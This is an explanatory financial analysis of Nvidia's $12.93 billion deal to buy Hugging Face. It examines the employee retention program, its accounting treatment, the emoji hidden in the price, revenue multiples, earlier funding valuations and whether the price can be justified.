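Most employees will probably get less than the average, because buyers concentrate retention awards on the people who are hardest to replace. If the three founders and a dozen senior engineers received half of the program, the other 235 employees at a company of 250 would average about $2.1 million each. That is still a lot of money to give up by leaving, so the program should be effective at keeping employees until their awards finish vesting.

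### How the two parts appear in Nvidia's accounts

Topic 805 classifies a payment as acquisition cost or as pay according to its purpose. A payment that employees lose when they leave is pay for future work, even if the buyer negotiated it as part of the deal and included it in the announced price.

Nvidia will not deduct most of the purchase price from its reported profit. At closing, it will list what it has bought, such as cash, software, customer relationships and the brand, at fair value. It will record the rest of the price as goodwill, an asset that listed US companies test each year for a loss of value instead of writing down on a schedule. Only some of the listed assets, such as software and customer relationships, become a regular expense. If Nvidia valued those two at $3 billion and gave them a life of ten years, its reported profit would be $300 million lower each year.

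The retention program is less than a tenth of the size but could reduce profit by a similar amount. If the $1.0 billion is spread evenly over four years, the expense would be $250 million a year, or about $63 million a quarter. Nvidia reported operating expenses of $9.2 billion for the quarter ended October 25, so the program would add about 0.7%. US accounting rules base this expense on the share price on the grant date, so later rises don't increase it. If an employee leaves early, Nvidia reverses the expense it has recorded for the shares they forfeit.

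Some of the $11.9 billion may end up as pay too. If employees have options that won't have vested by closing, Nvidia may replace them with its own equity on the same schedule. An employee halfway through the vesting period has earned half, so roughly half of the replacement's value would count toward the acquisition cost and the rest would become a pay expense over the remaining years. Part of what the founders receive for their shares may also count as pay if Nvidia has made it depend on their staying, as buyers often do. Nvidia could therefore report an acquisition cost somewhat below $11.9 billion in its fiscal 2028 accounts, and it almost certainly won't report $12.93 billion.

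### The emoji in the price

The headline price is the hugging face emoji's Unicode number, 129,303, times $100,000. Unicode itself writes that number as U+1F917, in base 16, where the letter F stands for 15. Converting it to decimal gives:

(1 × 65,536) + (15 × 4,096) + (9 × 256) + (1 × 16) + 7 = 129,303

Cook (2026), in *Hugging Face Easter Egg*, checked this with a few lines of Python, which also returned the character's official name, HUGGING FACE.

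Huang wrote out all the digits in his announcement but didn't explain them. Delangue did the same, adding a yellow heart and a green one, in a post that 24/7 Wall St.'s *Nvidia's $12.93 Billion Hugging Face Deal Moves It Deep Into AI Software* (2026) reproduces. Wolf came closest to a confirmation. He hinted when the deal was announced that the price hid one joke about each company, according to *英伟达收购Hugging Face的金额里，藏着两个彩蛋* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网.

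The joke about Nvidia is that #129303 is the web color code for a green that 凤凰网 considers very close to Nvidia's. These codes have six base-16 digits, two each for red, green and blue. "Very close" is a little generous, since Nvidia's own green, #76B900, contains much more red and looks closer to lime.

Lausson (2026), in *12 930 300 000 dollars*, is sure that the number isn't random, while heise online's *WTF* (2026) suggests only that it could be an allusion. The press reported Wolf's hint secondhand, but coincidence is a poor explanation anyway, because only one of the about 10,000 multiples of $100,000 between $12.5 billion and $13.5 billion matches the emoji.

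The emoji figure is $30.3 million above the $12.9 billion that The Information reported before the signing. The companies could have made up that difference by setting the maximum size of the retention program, without changing what stockholders receive. Choosing the emoji figure therefore needn't have cost Nvidia anything, and its last few digits aren't evidence of how Nvidia valued Hugging Face.

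## Where does the figure of 86 times revenue come from, and how firm is it?

The figure is the headline price divided by an estimate of Hugging Face's annualized revenue: $12,930.3 million ÷ $150 million = 86.2. Nvidia announced the price, but the revenue estimate comes from one press report that neither company appears to have confirmed. The only revenue figure Delangue is known to have given publicly, two months earlier, was a third lower.

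### One report behind the $150 million

The Information published *Hugging Face Annualized Revenue Jumps 50% to $150 Million* on August 24, 2026, the day after the first news of a possible sale. Techzine's *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* credits the number to that report and adds that neither company answered questions.

Other outlets repeat The Information's $150 million figure without saying where it came from. The Next Web used it to calculate the multiple of 86 on the day of the announcement. Nolan puts the figure in the same sentence as Hugging Face's statement that it was nearing profitability, so a reader could easily think the company had supplied both. Sacra, a research firm that estimates private companies' finances, gives $150 million for August as its own estimate in *Hugging Face*. But the amount, month and 50% rise all match The Information's, so Sacra's estimate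 probably isn't independent.

Neither Huang's announcement nor secwatch.observer's summary of the 8-K includes a revenue figure. Nvidia presumably knows the actual number, because buyers normally examine a company's accounts before signing.

The Information correctly named the buyer and the price two days after publishing its estimate, which is a reason to take the estimate seriously. But Hugging Face was seeking bids through a bank at the time, so anyone on the selling side had a reason to pass on the most flattering figure available.

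### Which price to use

The 86 counts the full retention program as part of the price. With only the $11.9 billion purchase price, the multiple is 79.

The lower figure, 79 times revenue, is better for judging what Nvidia is paying for the business, because the retention program is pay for future work and Nvidia would have to pay its new employees something anyway. The 86 is more useful to an Nvidia stockholder who wants to know the most the deal could cost, because new shares for employees slightly reduce everyone else's stake. The Next Web writes that the price "values" Hugging Face at 86 times revenue, but strictly the valuation is 79 times revenue.

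Hugging Face's own cash could lower the multiple further. The buyer of a company also gets its cash, so analysts often subtract cash from the price and add debt to get the enterprise value.

Hugging Face's cash affects the multiple far less than the uncertainty about revenue does. Its current cash balance isn't public, but subtracting the roughly $200 million that Delangue said was unspent in November 2025 would lower the multiple from 79 to 78. Subtracting every dollar the company ever raised would lower it to 77. It may be wrong to subtract any cash, since Nvidia may be paying extra for it at closing.

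### $100 million in June, $150 million in August

Delangue posted in late June that Hugging Face had passed $100 million in annual run rate, according to State of AI's *The Frontier Labs Ate Hugging Face's Future. $13 Billion Is What's Left* (2026). He presented this as the result of a deliberate trade-off to keep the platform free for 97% of users and build a business on the rest. State of AI used his figure to calculate a multiple of about 130 on the same day that The Information reported the higher revenue figure.

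The two figures may not measure the same thing. "Run rate" usually means annualized revenue, which can include revenue of any kind. "Annual recurring revenue" is narrower and should include only subscriptions and contracts that the company expects to continue. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz used the narrower term for the $100 million when it published a July interview with Delangue, *Hugging Face’s CEO on Open Source AI, Model Routing* (Delangue, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026). Sacra uses the narrower term for both figures. If the June figure covers only recurring revenue and the August figure covers all revenue, part of the increase comes from the change in definition.

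Both figures most likely count all revenue, and the narrower term was probably used loosely. A 50% rise to $150 million implies a starting point of $100 million, which is Delangue's number, so The Information evidently treated the two figures as comparable.

But annualized revenue would then have grown strangely fast after June. Sacra estimates that it rose by $19 million in six months, from $81 million at the end of 2025 to $100 million in June. It would have had to rise by another $50 million in the next two months.

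Subscriptions rarely grow that fast. State of AI says about 50,000 organizations pay Hugging Face and mistakenly puts the average at $667 a year each. The correct average is $2,000 ($100 million ÷ 50,000), which covers about eight people at the $20 per user per month that Sacra lists for team plans. To reach $150 million over the summer from subscriptions alone, Hugging Face would have had to increase the average from eight users per customer to twelve, or find 25,000 more paying organizations.

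Computing revenue can rise much faster, because customers pay for what they use. PYMNTS, citing Reuters, reports that demand for open-weight models has grown as companies look for cheaper AI. But State of AI cites a finding by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that open models' share of companies' language-model use fell from 19% to 11% in 2025. Strong new Chinese models appeared later, in the summer of 2026, so a real surge in use is possible.

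Hardware could also explain much of the increase. Hugging Face's robotic duck brought in more than $5 million in its first five days on sale. If those five days fell in the month behind the August figure, and Hugging Face multiplied that month by twelve, the duck would account for $60 million of the $150 million, more than the whole increase since June. The launch may have come too late to count, and under accounting rules a company can't record a pre-order as revenue until it delivers the product. But annualized revenue isn't audited, and nobody has published what this figure includes.

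### How the period changes the result

Companies can annualize revenue by multiplying the latest month by twelve, as in the Tern example. Some multiply the latest quarter by four instead, which gives a lower figure when revenue is growing quickly.

Suppose Hugging Face's revenue did grow smoothly from an annualized $100 million in June to $150 million in August. Its monthly revenue would have been about $8.3 million in June, $10.2 million in July and $12.5 million in August:

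- the latest month × 12 = $150 million, for a multiple of 86
- the latest quarter × 4 = $124 million, for a multiple of 104

Both figures describe the same business on the same day. The monthly method is closer to the current pace if the growth lasts, but it gives an unusual month three times as much weight. This is a particular problem for a company that rents out computing power. Hugging Face's Training Cluster service bills customers only while a training run lasts, so a customer that spends $1 million on a run in August adds $12 million to annualized revenue, even though it may not return in September.

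Revenue over the past twelve months avoids this problem, though it understates a growing company's current revenue. Combining Sacra's estimates gives roughly $95 million for the year to August 2026. On that basis, the headline price is about 136 times revenue and the purchase price is about 125 times.

Sacra's estimates are uncertain. It now estimates that Hugging Face's annual recurring revenue was $35 million at the end of 2023, but an earlier Sacra report gave $70 million for the same date. The lower figure fits better with press reports from the time. Victor and Efrati wrote in *Salesforce Leads Financing of AI Startup at More Than $4 Billion Valuation* that the 2023 round valued the company at more than 100 times annualized revenue. At a valuation of $4.5 billion, that implies revenue of less than $45 million. Although Sacra follows Hugging Face closely, its earlier estimate was apparently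 twice the correct figure, and it published a growth rate of 367% based on that estimate.

### The range of multiples

This table shows the multiple for both prices at three levels of revenue:

| Annualized revenue | Headline price ($12.93 billion) | Purchase price ($11.9 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million (Delangue, June 2026) | 129 | 119 |
| $150 million (The Information, August 2026) | 86 | 79 |
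| $200 million (hypothetical) | 65 | 60 |

The choice of price changes the multiple by about 8%, while the choice between the June and August revenue figures changes it by half. The best single figure for the multiple at signing is probably 79, because The Information's estimate is the most recent and nothing directly contradicts it. If a large part of the August figure came from robots or one-off computing jobs, though, the multiple of revenue likely to repeat would be well above 100. The multiple of total revenue at signing is unlikely to have been much below 79, since that would require revenue above the highest published estimate.

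### The multiple at closing

Nvidia expects the purchase to close in the first half of 2027. The price should change little before then, but Hugging Face's revenue could change a lot.

Sacra estimates that annualized revenue grew 53% in 2025. If it keeps growing at that rate from $150 million, it will be around $179 million at the end of January and $214 million at the end of June. The purchase price would then be 66 or 56 times revenue, depending on when the deal closes. If revenue instead kept growing 50% every two months, it would pass $1.1 billion by the end of June and the multiple would fall to about 10. Almost no company sustains such growth, which is another reason to suspect that something unusual happened over the summer.

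Revenue could also fall. If the duck did contribute $60 million and its sales have since stopped, annualized revenue would be back at $90 million, and the purchase price would be 132 times that. Some customers may also leave because they don't want to depend on Nvidia. Sacra says most of Hugging Face's revenue has historically come from managed versions of its product for large companies, and it lists Amazon and Microsoft, which both design their own AI chips, as customers.

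Nvidia is also a Hugging Face customer, and its payments will stop counting as revenue in the combined company's accounts once the deal closes, because payments between parts of the same company cancel out. At $20 a month each, Nvidia's almost 2,000 users would cost it less than $500,000 a year, which is too little to matter. But Sacra's earlier report also lists Nvidia among the companies whose consulting contracts drove Hugging Face's growth in 2023. Sacra says Hugging Face has since cut back on consulting, so Nvidia's total spending is probably a small part of revenue now, though nobody has published the figure.

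Both sides expected growth when they signed, and the price presumably already reflects it. The multiple at signing shows what Nvidia agreed to pay given what it knew then. A lower multiple at closing would be an early sign that the growth had arrived, not evidence that Nvidia had negotiated a better price.

### Profit and margins

Hugging Face was close to profitability in July 2026, according to Delangue. State of AI reports that he said this on Equity, a TechCrunch podcast, and added that the company had only recently started spending the money it raised in 2023.

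His remarks about cash support this. Hugging Face had raised about $160 million before the 2023 round. If it had spent about $200 million by November 2025, it had used all of that earlier money and only about $40 million of the $235 million it raised in 2023. Its spending would then have exceeded its income by an average of a little over $20 million a year since 2016, which is modest for an AI company with millions of users.

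"Close to profitability" is ambiguous, because startups often leave employee stock costs out of the profit figures they quote, and some mean only that they have stopped using up cash. Hugging Face hasn't published a profit, loss or margin. If Delangue meant ordinary profit, and revenue was running at about $100 million a year when he spoke, total costs were probably a little above $100 million a year.

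A rise in revenue to $150 million would not necessarily have made Hugging Face profitable, because that depends on what it sold. An extra subscription costs very little to provide, but an extra hour of computing requires a GPU, and an extra duck has to be built and shipped.

A revenue multiple doesn't measure profit. Suppose Hugging Face keeps 80 cents of each dollar of subscription revenue after direct costs, and 20 cents of each dollar of computing revenue. These margins are invented, but the gap between them is realistic. The headline price is 86 times revenue of $150 million. If all of that revenue came from subscriptions, the company would have $120 million left to pay its staff and other costs, and the price would be 108 times that amount. If it all came from computing, the company would have $30 million left, and the price would be 431 times that.

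Some of Hugging Face's revenue may have no margin. The company lets users run models on the machines of outside providers such as Together AI and bills them through their Hugging Face accounts. Sacra says Hugging Face charges the providers' standard rates with no markup. If Hugging Face counts the whole bill as revenue, this spending lowers the multiple without adding to profit. Accounting rules generally allow a company that only passes on a payment to count just the part it keeps, but a company can define annualized revenue however it likes.

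Hugging Face's margins could also change under Nvidia even if its revenue didn't. Nolan notes that Hugging Face runs its paid hosting services on Nvidia GPUs. The cost of that computing now includes Nvidia's profit on the chips and often a cloud provider's profit. If Nvidia supplied the machines directly after closing, it would keep both profits, so the same $150 million of revenue would be worth more to Nvidia than it was to Hugging Face.

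## How does the price compare with Hugging Face's earlier valuations?

The $11.9 billion purchase price is 2.6 times Hugging Face's valuation in its last funding round in August 2023. It is 1.7 times the valuation in an Nvidia offer that Hugging Face reportedly turned down in late 2025. Revenue has probably grown faster than the price since 2023, which would mean Nvidia is paying a lower multiple of revenue than the 2023 investors did. That is a little surprising, because buyers usually pay extra to own a whole company.

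### Funding from 2016 to 2023

In a funding round, the lead investor negotiates the price and the others usually join on the same terms.

| Date | Amount | Lead investor | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | €400,000 | None named (Betaworks and The Chernin Group took part) | Not public |
| March 2017 | $1.2 million | None named (Betaworks, SV Angel and Kevin Durant took part) | Not public |
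| May 2018 | $4 million | A.Capital Ventures | Not public |
| December 2019 | $15 million | Lux Capital | Not public |
| March 2021 | $40 million | Addition | Not public |
| May 2022 | $100 million | Lux Capital | $2.0 billion |
| August 2023 | $235 million | Salesforce Ventures | $4.5 billion |

The six dollar amounts add up to $395.2 million, which matches the total of about $395 million that Delangue gave in Bloomberg's *AI Startup Hugging Face Valued at $4.5 Billion After Raising Funding* (2023). The €400,000 was therefore probably part of the $1.2 million that Hugging Face announced on Product Hunt in 2017. AlleyWatch, a New York startup publication, counted three rounds totaling $20.2 million as of the 2019 investment, with no separate round for the €400,000. The dates come from startup databases, Tech.eu for 2016 and Seedtable for the rest.

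The $2 billion valuation from 2022 is well supported. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Hugging Face raises $100M in funding at $2B valuation* (2022) described it only as reported, but Lux Capital, the lead investor, confirmed it in *The emoji helping the machine learning community learn faster*. Lux already owned part of the company, so it had a reason to favor a high valuation, but Sequoia and Coatue, two large investment firms, also invested.

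Before the 2023 round closed, Maginative's *Hugging Face Closes In On $4 Billion Valuation With New Fundraise* reported that Hugging Face was weighing competing offers and hoped to raise at least $200 million. The company ultimately raised $235 million at a $4.5 billion valuation. *Hugging Face Raises $235M, Soaring to $4.5B Valuation* (2023) lists the investors as Salesforce Ventures, Amazon, Google, Nvidia, IBM, Intel, AMD, Qualcomm and Sound Ventures. Hugging Face announced the valuation itself, and Latham & Watkins (2023), the law firm that advised Nvidia on its investment, gives the same figure.

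### The $7 billion offer that Hugging Face declined

In late 2025, Nvidia offered to invest $500 million in Hugging Face at a $7 billion valuation, according to a Financial Times report that cited people familiar with the proposal. The offer was more than the company had raised in total since 2016. OODA Loop's *Why AI start-up Hugging Face turned down a $500mn Nvidia deal* carries the opening of the report.

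Hugging Face wouldn't discuss the offer, so the amounts come from anonymous sources. The company did tell the newspaper that it didn't want a single dominant investor that could sway its decisions.

The Next Web interpreted the refusal as an objection to Nvidia's influence rather than an attempt to get a better price. Hugging Face's finances support that reading, since the company still had about half of its money and didn't need more. Nvidia would have owned only about 7%, too little for control, but large investors often negotiate a board seat or a veto over some decisions. If Nvidia had done so, AMD and Google might have doubted that the platform would treat their chips fairly.

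The price may have mattered too. If the $7 billion included the new money, Nvidia would have paid $500 million for a stake worth $850 million at the purchase price less than a year later. By refusing, Hugging Face's existing stockholders avoided selling the stake for $350 million less than that, although they couldn't have known this at the time.

The founders' objection to a dominant investor obviously applies even more to a sale of the whole company. Delangue explains the change by the debate over open models and his growing confidence in Nvidia, but several other things had also changed by August 2026:

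- Annualized revenue had risen from about $81 million at the end of 2025, by Sacra's estimate, to a reported $150 million. A buyer could justify a much higher price.
- Hugging Face had recently asked OpenAI for $100 million toward its computing costs, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face explores a sale at a $13bn valuation*. That is a quarter of all the money it had ever raised, so the cost of growing may have worried the founders more than their remarks about profitability suggest.
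- Other companies wanted to buy it, so the founders could compare Nvidia with another owner as well as with independence.

A minority investment may also have been the worst arrangement for a platform that wanted to look neutral. Hugging Face would have had to defend its independence with Nvidia as a leading shareholder, while still funding its own growth. In a sale it gives up its independence, but Nvidia pays its stockholders for that and takes over funding its growth. This is only an inference from the terms, and none of the founders has explained the decision this way.

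### How much Hugging Face's value rose

The increase depends on the starting point and on which of the two prices you use:

| Earlier valuation | Purchase price ($11.9 billion) | Headline price ($12.93 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| $2.0 billion (May 2022) | 6.0 times | 6.5 times |
| $4.5 billion (August 2023) | 2.6 times | 2.9 times |
| $7.0 billion (late 2025, declined) | 1.7 times | 1.8 times |

Most coverage uses the headline price, so many articles describe the valuation as nearly tripling. The purchase price is the better comparison because the $4.5 billion also covered only shares, not future pay.

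Hugging Face's valuation rose from $4.5 billion on August 24, 2023 to $11.9 billion at the signing on September 2, 2026, an increase of about 38% a year. If the $7 billion offer that the founders declined was a fair price, the company's value rose by about 21% a year until late 2025 and then by 70% in roughly nine months. About two thirds of the $7.4 billion increase would have come after the founders declined the offer. If $7 billion was too low, more of the increase came earlier.

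An investor's return is lower than the rise in the company's value if the company issues new shares after the investment. Suppose Hugging Face had 45 million shares in 2023, each worth $100, and has since issued another 4.5 million to employees and to the owners of businesses it bought, such as Pollen Robotics in 2025. The purchase price would then be about $240 per share, which is 2.4 times the 2023 share price, even though the company as a whole would be worth 2.6 times as much. The investor's annual return up to signing would be 34% instead of 38%.

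The real share count isn't public. The effect is probably modest, because Hugging Face hasn't raised outside money since 2023. A post-money valuation also usually counts shares the company has set aside for future employees, so grants from that reserve don't reduce an investor's percentage.

Hugging Face's valuation rose from $2.0 billion in 2022 to $4.5 billion in 2023, a factor of 2.25. The value of its existing shares rose less, because $235 million of the new valuation was cash from the investors. Without that cash, the existing shares were worth $4.265 billion, or 2.13 times the 2022 valuation. This fits what a source told Victor and Efrati at the time, that the round more than doubled the share price.

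Investors also have to wait until closing for their money. With the invented share count above, an investor from the 2023 round would earn about 29% a year if the deal closed at the end of January 2027 and 26% if it closed at the end of June. That is a good return, but Nvidia's own stock did better. Nvidia's value more than quadrupled, from about $1.2 trillion when it invested in Hugging Face to $5.1 trillion in late August 2026.

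### Revenue multiples since 2022

Past multiples rest on outside revenue estimates, so most of them are ranges:

| Date | Valuation or price | Revenue estimate | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | $2.0 billion | $10 million to $15 million | 133 to 200 |
| August 2023 | $4.5 billion | $30 million to $45 million | 100 to 150 |
| Late 2025 (declined) | $7.0 billion | $81 million | 86 |
| September 2026 | $11.9 billion | $100 million to $150 million | 79 to 119 |

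The 2022 range uses Contrary Research's figures of about $10 million in revenue for 2021 and $15 million for 2022. Both figures cover full calendar years, and annualized revenue in May 2022 was probably between them.

Sacra estimates Hugging Face's revenue at about $30 million as of August 2023. Maginative's sources put it at $30 million to $50 million, but the revenue multiple that Victor and Efrati reported rules out anything above $45 million.

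Contrary Research still lists much higher revenue figures of $70 million for 2023 and $130 million for 2024. With $70 million, the 2023 multiple would be only 64, and Nvidia would be paying a higher multiple than the earlier investors did. But Delangue announced in June 2026 that Hugging Face's revenue had passed $100 million. If revenue had been $130 million in 2024, it would have had to fall below $100 million and then recover, and nobody has reported that. Sacra has also dropped the $70 million figure.

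The revenue multiple fell if revenue grew more than the company's value, which rose 2.6-fold. If revenue was $150 million in August 2026, the multiple fell unless revenue in August 2023 was above $57 million, and every estimate from that summer is lower. If only the $100 million that Delangue announced in June is reliable, the cutoff drops to $38 million. That is within the range of estimates for 2023, so the multiple could have risen or fallen.

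On August 24, State of AI calculated multiples of about 128 in 2023 and 130 in 2026, and concluded that investors hadn't changed their view of the company at all. But on August 27, its *Hugging Face Just Sold for a Lower Multiple Than It Raised At* (2026) put the multiple at 100 to 150 in 2023 and 86 in 2026. The main difference is that the earlier article used revenue of $100 million and the later one used $150 million. The earlier article also used a price of $13 billion. With the purchase price and the same revenue figures, the multiple falls slightly, from about 129 to 119.

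The revenue multiple has therefore probably fallen. Based on the August revenue figure, it fell by between a fifth and a half, depending on what revenue was in 2023. Based on Sacra's estimates, revenue grew fivefold and the multiple fell from 150 to 79.

Slower growth can explain a drop of that size. Hugging Face's revenue had more than tripled in the months before the 2023 round, according to Maginative. By Sacra's estimates, it then grew by about 50% a year in 2024 and 2025. An investor who pays 150 times revenue and expects it to triple within a year is paying 50 times the next year's revenue. At 79 times revenue and expected growth of 50%, the multiple is 53. So Nvidia may be paying about the same multiple of the coming year's revenue as the 2023 investors thought they were. Those investors were too optimistic, since revenue was only about $53 million at the end of 2024.

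The price Nvidia agreed to pay in August 2026 was 70% higher than its declined offer of late 2025. Hugging Face's estimated revenue rose by 85% over the same period, so Nvidia is paying slightly less per dollar of revenue than it first offered.

### Why a whole company usually costs more than a stake

The valuations from 2022, 2023 and 2025 come from offers for small stakes, between 5% and about 7% of the company. Nvidia is buying the whole company, and the extra amount a buyer pays for that is called a control premium.

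A minority investor can vote and give advice, but mostly has to rely on the managers to raise the value of the shares. An owner can replace the managers, change prices, combine the company's work with its own and keep all the profit. For example, Nvidia could assign its own engineers and computers to the Hub, which it couldn't force Hugging Face to accept with only a 7% stake.

The sellers also give up more by selling the whole company than by selling a twentieth of it, because they keep none of the future gains. Brandon Reeves of Lux Capital, who joined Hugging Face's board in 2019, has said that it could become a $50 billion to $100 billion company, according to Contrary Research. A founder who believed that might accept a low valuation when selling a small stake but would want a much higher one when selling the whole company.

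Several investors can share a funding round, as nine did in 2023, but only one company can buy Hugging Face. If several companies compete to buy it, the price depends heavily on how much the second-highest bidder will pay. For example, if three bidders would pay at most $10 billion, $11.5 billion and $20 billion, the bidding would stop just above $11.5 billion, when the second-highest bidder drops out, even though the winner would have paid far more.

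The bidders may also have no good alternative. Dan Ives, an analyst at Yorkville Ives, told Estrada that "there is a scarcity in the Hugging Face asset". A company that wants to own the main site for sharing open models has to buy Hugging Face, whereas an investor who only wants a good return can back another AI startup.

Investor protections such as the liquidation preference have the opposite effect, because they make a stake more expensive. Nvidia gets no such protection when it buys the whole company and would bear any loss in value itself. If the protection was worth a tenth of the $235 million that investors paid in 2023, the shares alone would have cost them about $212 million, which puts the whole company at about $4.05 billion. The purchase price would then be 2.9 times the 2023 value rather than 2.6.

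A buyer can pay far more for a whole company than the valuation at which investors bought a stake in it. State of AI reports that Stripe, the payments company, agreed in August 2026 to pay more than $7 billion for OpenRouter, which directs customers' requests to different AI models. A funding round less than three months earlier had valued OpenRouter at around $1.3 billion. New revenue may explain some of that fivefold increase, but probably not most of it.

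Buyers of listed companies commonly pay 20% to 40% more than the market price. Hugging Face has no market price, but the declined offer, which valued it at 86 times revenue, gives a rough substitute. At that multiple, the $100 million in revenue that Delangue announced in June 2026 implies a value of $8.6 billion, and the purchase price includes a premium of about 38%, within the usual range. The $150 million reported in August implies a value of $13.0 billion, which is more than Nvidia is paying stockholders for the company.

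State of AI noticed the same oddity and suggested that Hugging Face hadn't held a real auction. That is hard to reconcile with the hiring of a bank and Huang's statement that there were other bidders. More likely, the bidders didn't expect all of the summer's extra revenue to last and based their valuations on revenue closer to $100 million. The 2025 offer may also have been high for a minority stake, because Nvidia had strategic reasons to want influence over the platform and may have been willing to pay extra for it.

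## Can the price be justified?

The $11.9 billion price is hard to justify on Hugging Face's business alone. Its revenue would have to grow by about two thirds a year for five years to give the buyer an ordinary return. Nvidia can defend the price more easily than most buyers could, because a rise of less than 1% in its own sales would pay for the deal. Owning Hugging Face may or may not cause even that small rise, and if it does, nobody will be able to identify it in Nvidia's accounts.

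### Hugging Face on its own

Suppose an investment fund with no interest in chips had paid the purchase price and wanted to earn 10% a year, roughly the long-run return on US stocks. Hugging Face has little or no profit to pay out, so the whole return has to come from selling the company later:

- After five years, the company must be worth $11.9 billion × 1.1⁵ = $19.2 billion.
- If the next buyer pays 10 times revenue, Hugging Face needs revenue of about $1.9 billion.
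- Starting from the estimated $150 million, that means growth of about 67% a year.

Ten times revenue would still be a high price for a large software company. If Hugging Face kept 25% of its revenue as profit, the next buyer would be paying 40 times profit at that price.

If revenue grew for five more years at 53%, Sacra's estimate for 2025, it would reach about $1.26 billion. The fund could then sell the company for $12.6 billion, a return of only about 1% a year. Even that is optimistic, since companies usually grow more slowly as they get larger.

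The assumption that matters most is the multiple the next buyer pays. This table changes it and keeps everything else the same:

| Next buyer pays | Revenue needed in five years | Growth needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times revenue | $3.8 billion | 91% |
| 10 times revenue | $1.9 billion | 67% |
| 20 times revenue | $960 million | 45% |
| 30 times revenue | $640 million | 34% |

If a buyer in 2031 paid 20 times revenue, Hugging Face's growth could slow a little and the fund would still earn its 10%. But a buyer would pay that much only if it expected several more years of fast growth. If only $100 million of today's revenue is likely to recur, the growth needed at 10 times revenue rises from 67% to 81% a year.

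State of AI, which says Nvidia got a discount, compares the headline price with revenue one year ahead. It correctly calculates that the price would be 43 times revenue if revenue doubles in that time. It also says that growth near the past twelve months' rate would bring the multiple into the twenties, but this doesn't follow. Sacra's estimates put revenue at around $70 million in August 2025, so it roughly doubled over those twelve months too. Revenue would have to triple to bring the multiple into the twenties.

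### What Nvidia needs to gain

Nvidia can also earn its return by selling more chips. A 10% return on the purchase price is $1.19 billion a year. In the quarter ended October 25, Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.9%, so it kept about 75 cents of each dollar of sales after the direct cost of its products. At that margin, it would need about $1.6 billion in extra sales a year. That is an increase of about 0.3%, since Nvidia sells $463 billion a year at that quarter's pace.

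Very little of the $1.6 billion a year in extra chip sales can come through Hugging Face itself, because that amount is more than ten times its revenue. Most of the extra chips would have to go to people who find a model on the Hub and run it somewhere else. The target works out to about $8,000 a year for each of the 200,000 companies on the platform, a fraction of the price of one data center GPU. Most of them would probably buy nothing extra, and a few hundred large ones would have to make up the total.

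The 0.3% leaves out several costs. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026) reproduces Nvidia's own forecasts, which include a tax rate of 16% to 18% and a fall in gross margin to between 71% and 72% next quarter. Extra sales also need some extra staff and research, and Nvidia's operating expenses were 7.9% of revenue in the October quarter. Adding these one at a time gives:

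| Costs included | Extra sales needed per year | Share of Nvidia's annualized revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Direct product costs only | $1.6 billion | 0.3% |
| Plus tax at 17% | $1.9 billion | 0.4% |
| Plus operating expenses | $2.1 billion | 0.5% |
| Plus a gross margin of 71.5% | $2.3 billion | 0.5% |

These figures assume the benefit lasts forever. If it lasted ten years and Hugging Face were then worthless, Nvidia would need about $3.7 billion in extra sales each year, or 0.8% of revenue. Delangue's target of 100 million users may also make the platform more expensive to run. Every additional $500 million a year in running costs would add about $800 million to the annual sales Nvidia needs.

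These adjustments matter much less than whether the sales would have happened anyway. A company that downloads a model from the Hub and rents Nvidia GPUs to run it would probably have rented them without the deal. If only a tenth of the sales that Nvidia traces to the Hub are new, it needs $16 billion of them a year to gain $1.6 billion.

Outsiders won't be able to check whether the price was justified. In November, Nvidia raised its forecast for revenue growth in fiscal 2028 from about 70% to about 75% (Kerravala, 2026, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*). Those five percentage points are worth more than $17 billion in revenue, several times what Hugging Face must add. An effect of $2 billion would be too small to distinguish from the normal error in Nvidia's forecasts.

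State of AI makes a similar calculation and calls the price insurance. Nvidia's data center revenue was running at $356 billion a year in the summer, and protecting 1% of that would preserve $3.56 billion in annual sales, so State of AI concludes that the price "comes back inside four years". But the calculation should use profit instead of sales. After product costs, operating expenses and tax, $3.56 billion of sales leaves around $2 billion, and Nvidia would need about six years to recover the price. Both estimates depend on the 1% figure, which State of AI calls a conservative guess.

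The purchase can reasonably be seen as insurance. Suppose there is a one in five chance that, without Hugging Face, Nvidia would lose 5% of its data center sales to other chips. The average loss is then 1% of those sales, and Nvidia could rationally pay for protection even though it would probably never need it. Few people would agree on either the probability or the size of the loss, so the argument over the price is mostly about strategy.

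### The strategic case

Ellerbroek, the Argent portfolio manager, thinks Nvidia is trying to protect its chip sales while large customers design chips of their own. He told Axios that Nvidia's answer is to "commoditize other layers", meaning to create enough competition among AI models and cloud providers to lower their prices, so that customers spend a larger share of their money on chips.

For example, a hospital group might spend $1 million a year on a closed model, of which $300,000 pays for Nvidia's chips. If the model's developer moves to its own chips, Nvidia loses that $300,000. If the hospital group switches to a free open model and keeps the same budget, it can run far more AI, and perhaps $600,000 goes to chips, most likely Nvidia's. But the group might keep the savings, and then Nvidia would gain less.

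Some evidence suggests that this is happening. Futurum Group reported in October that companies were using open-weight models for more of their routine work and that the gains were going to vendors of the underlying infrastructure. Morningstar expects open models to do heavy, repetitive work cheaply while closed models handle the most important tasks. Constellation Research's *Nvidia’s $12.93 billion Hugging Face acquisition validates open weight models* (2026) suggests that Nvidia wants a broad choice of open models so that the AI market grows beyond the leading labs.

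Ellerbroek's argument is a better explanation of why Nvidia wants open models to succeed than of why it should own the Hub, where people download them. The models are already free, so ownership helps only if Nvidia's money and engineers get more companies to use them than Hugging Face would have managed by itself. This is plausible, because many companies find it harder to run an open model than to send requests to OpenAI, and Nvidia knows a lot about making models run well.

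Ives, the Yorkville Ives analyst, defended the price to Estrada by pointing to Hugging Face's scarcity. Scarcity explains the high bidding, but it doesn't make the company worth the winning bid. When several bidders estimate the value of the same thing, the winner is often the one who overestimated it most. That risk matters less if the company is worth more to Nvidia than to the other bidders, and Nvidia does gain from open models in a way that a business software company like Salesforce wouldn't.

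Morningstar calls the deal immaterial to Nvidia's results but considers it wise as both an offensive and a defensive move. On the defensive side, if OpenAI and Anthropic both shift toward their own chips, Nvidia would benefit from having more competitive open models to offer. Morningstar left its estimate of Nvidia's fair value at $310 per share, but this is only weak support for the price. The purchase price is about 49 cents per Nvidia share, so Morningstar would have little reason to change its estimate even if it thought all the money was wasted.

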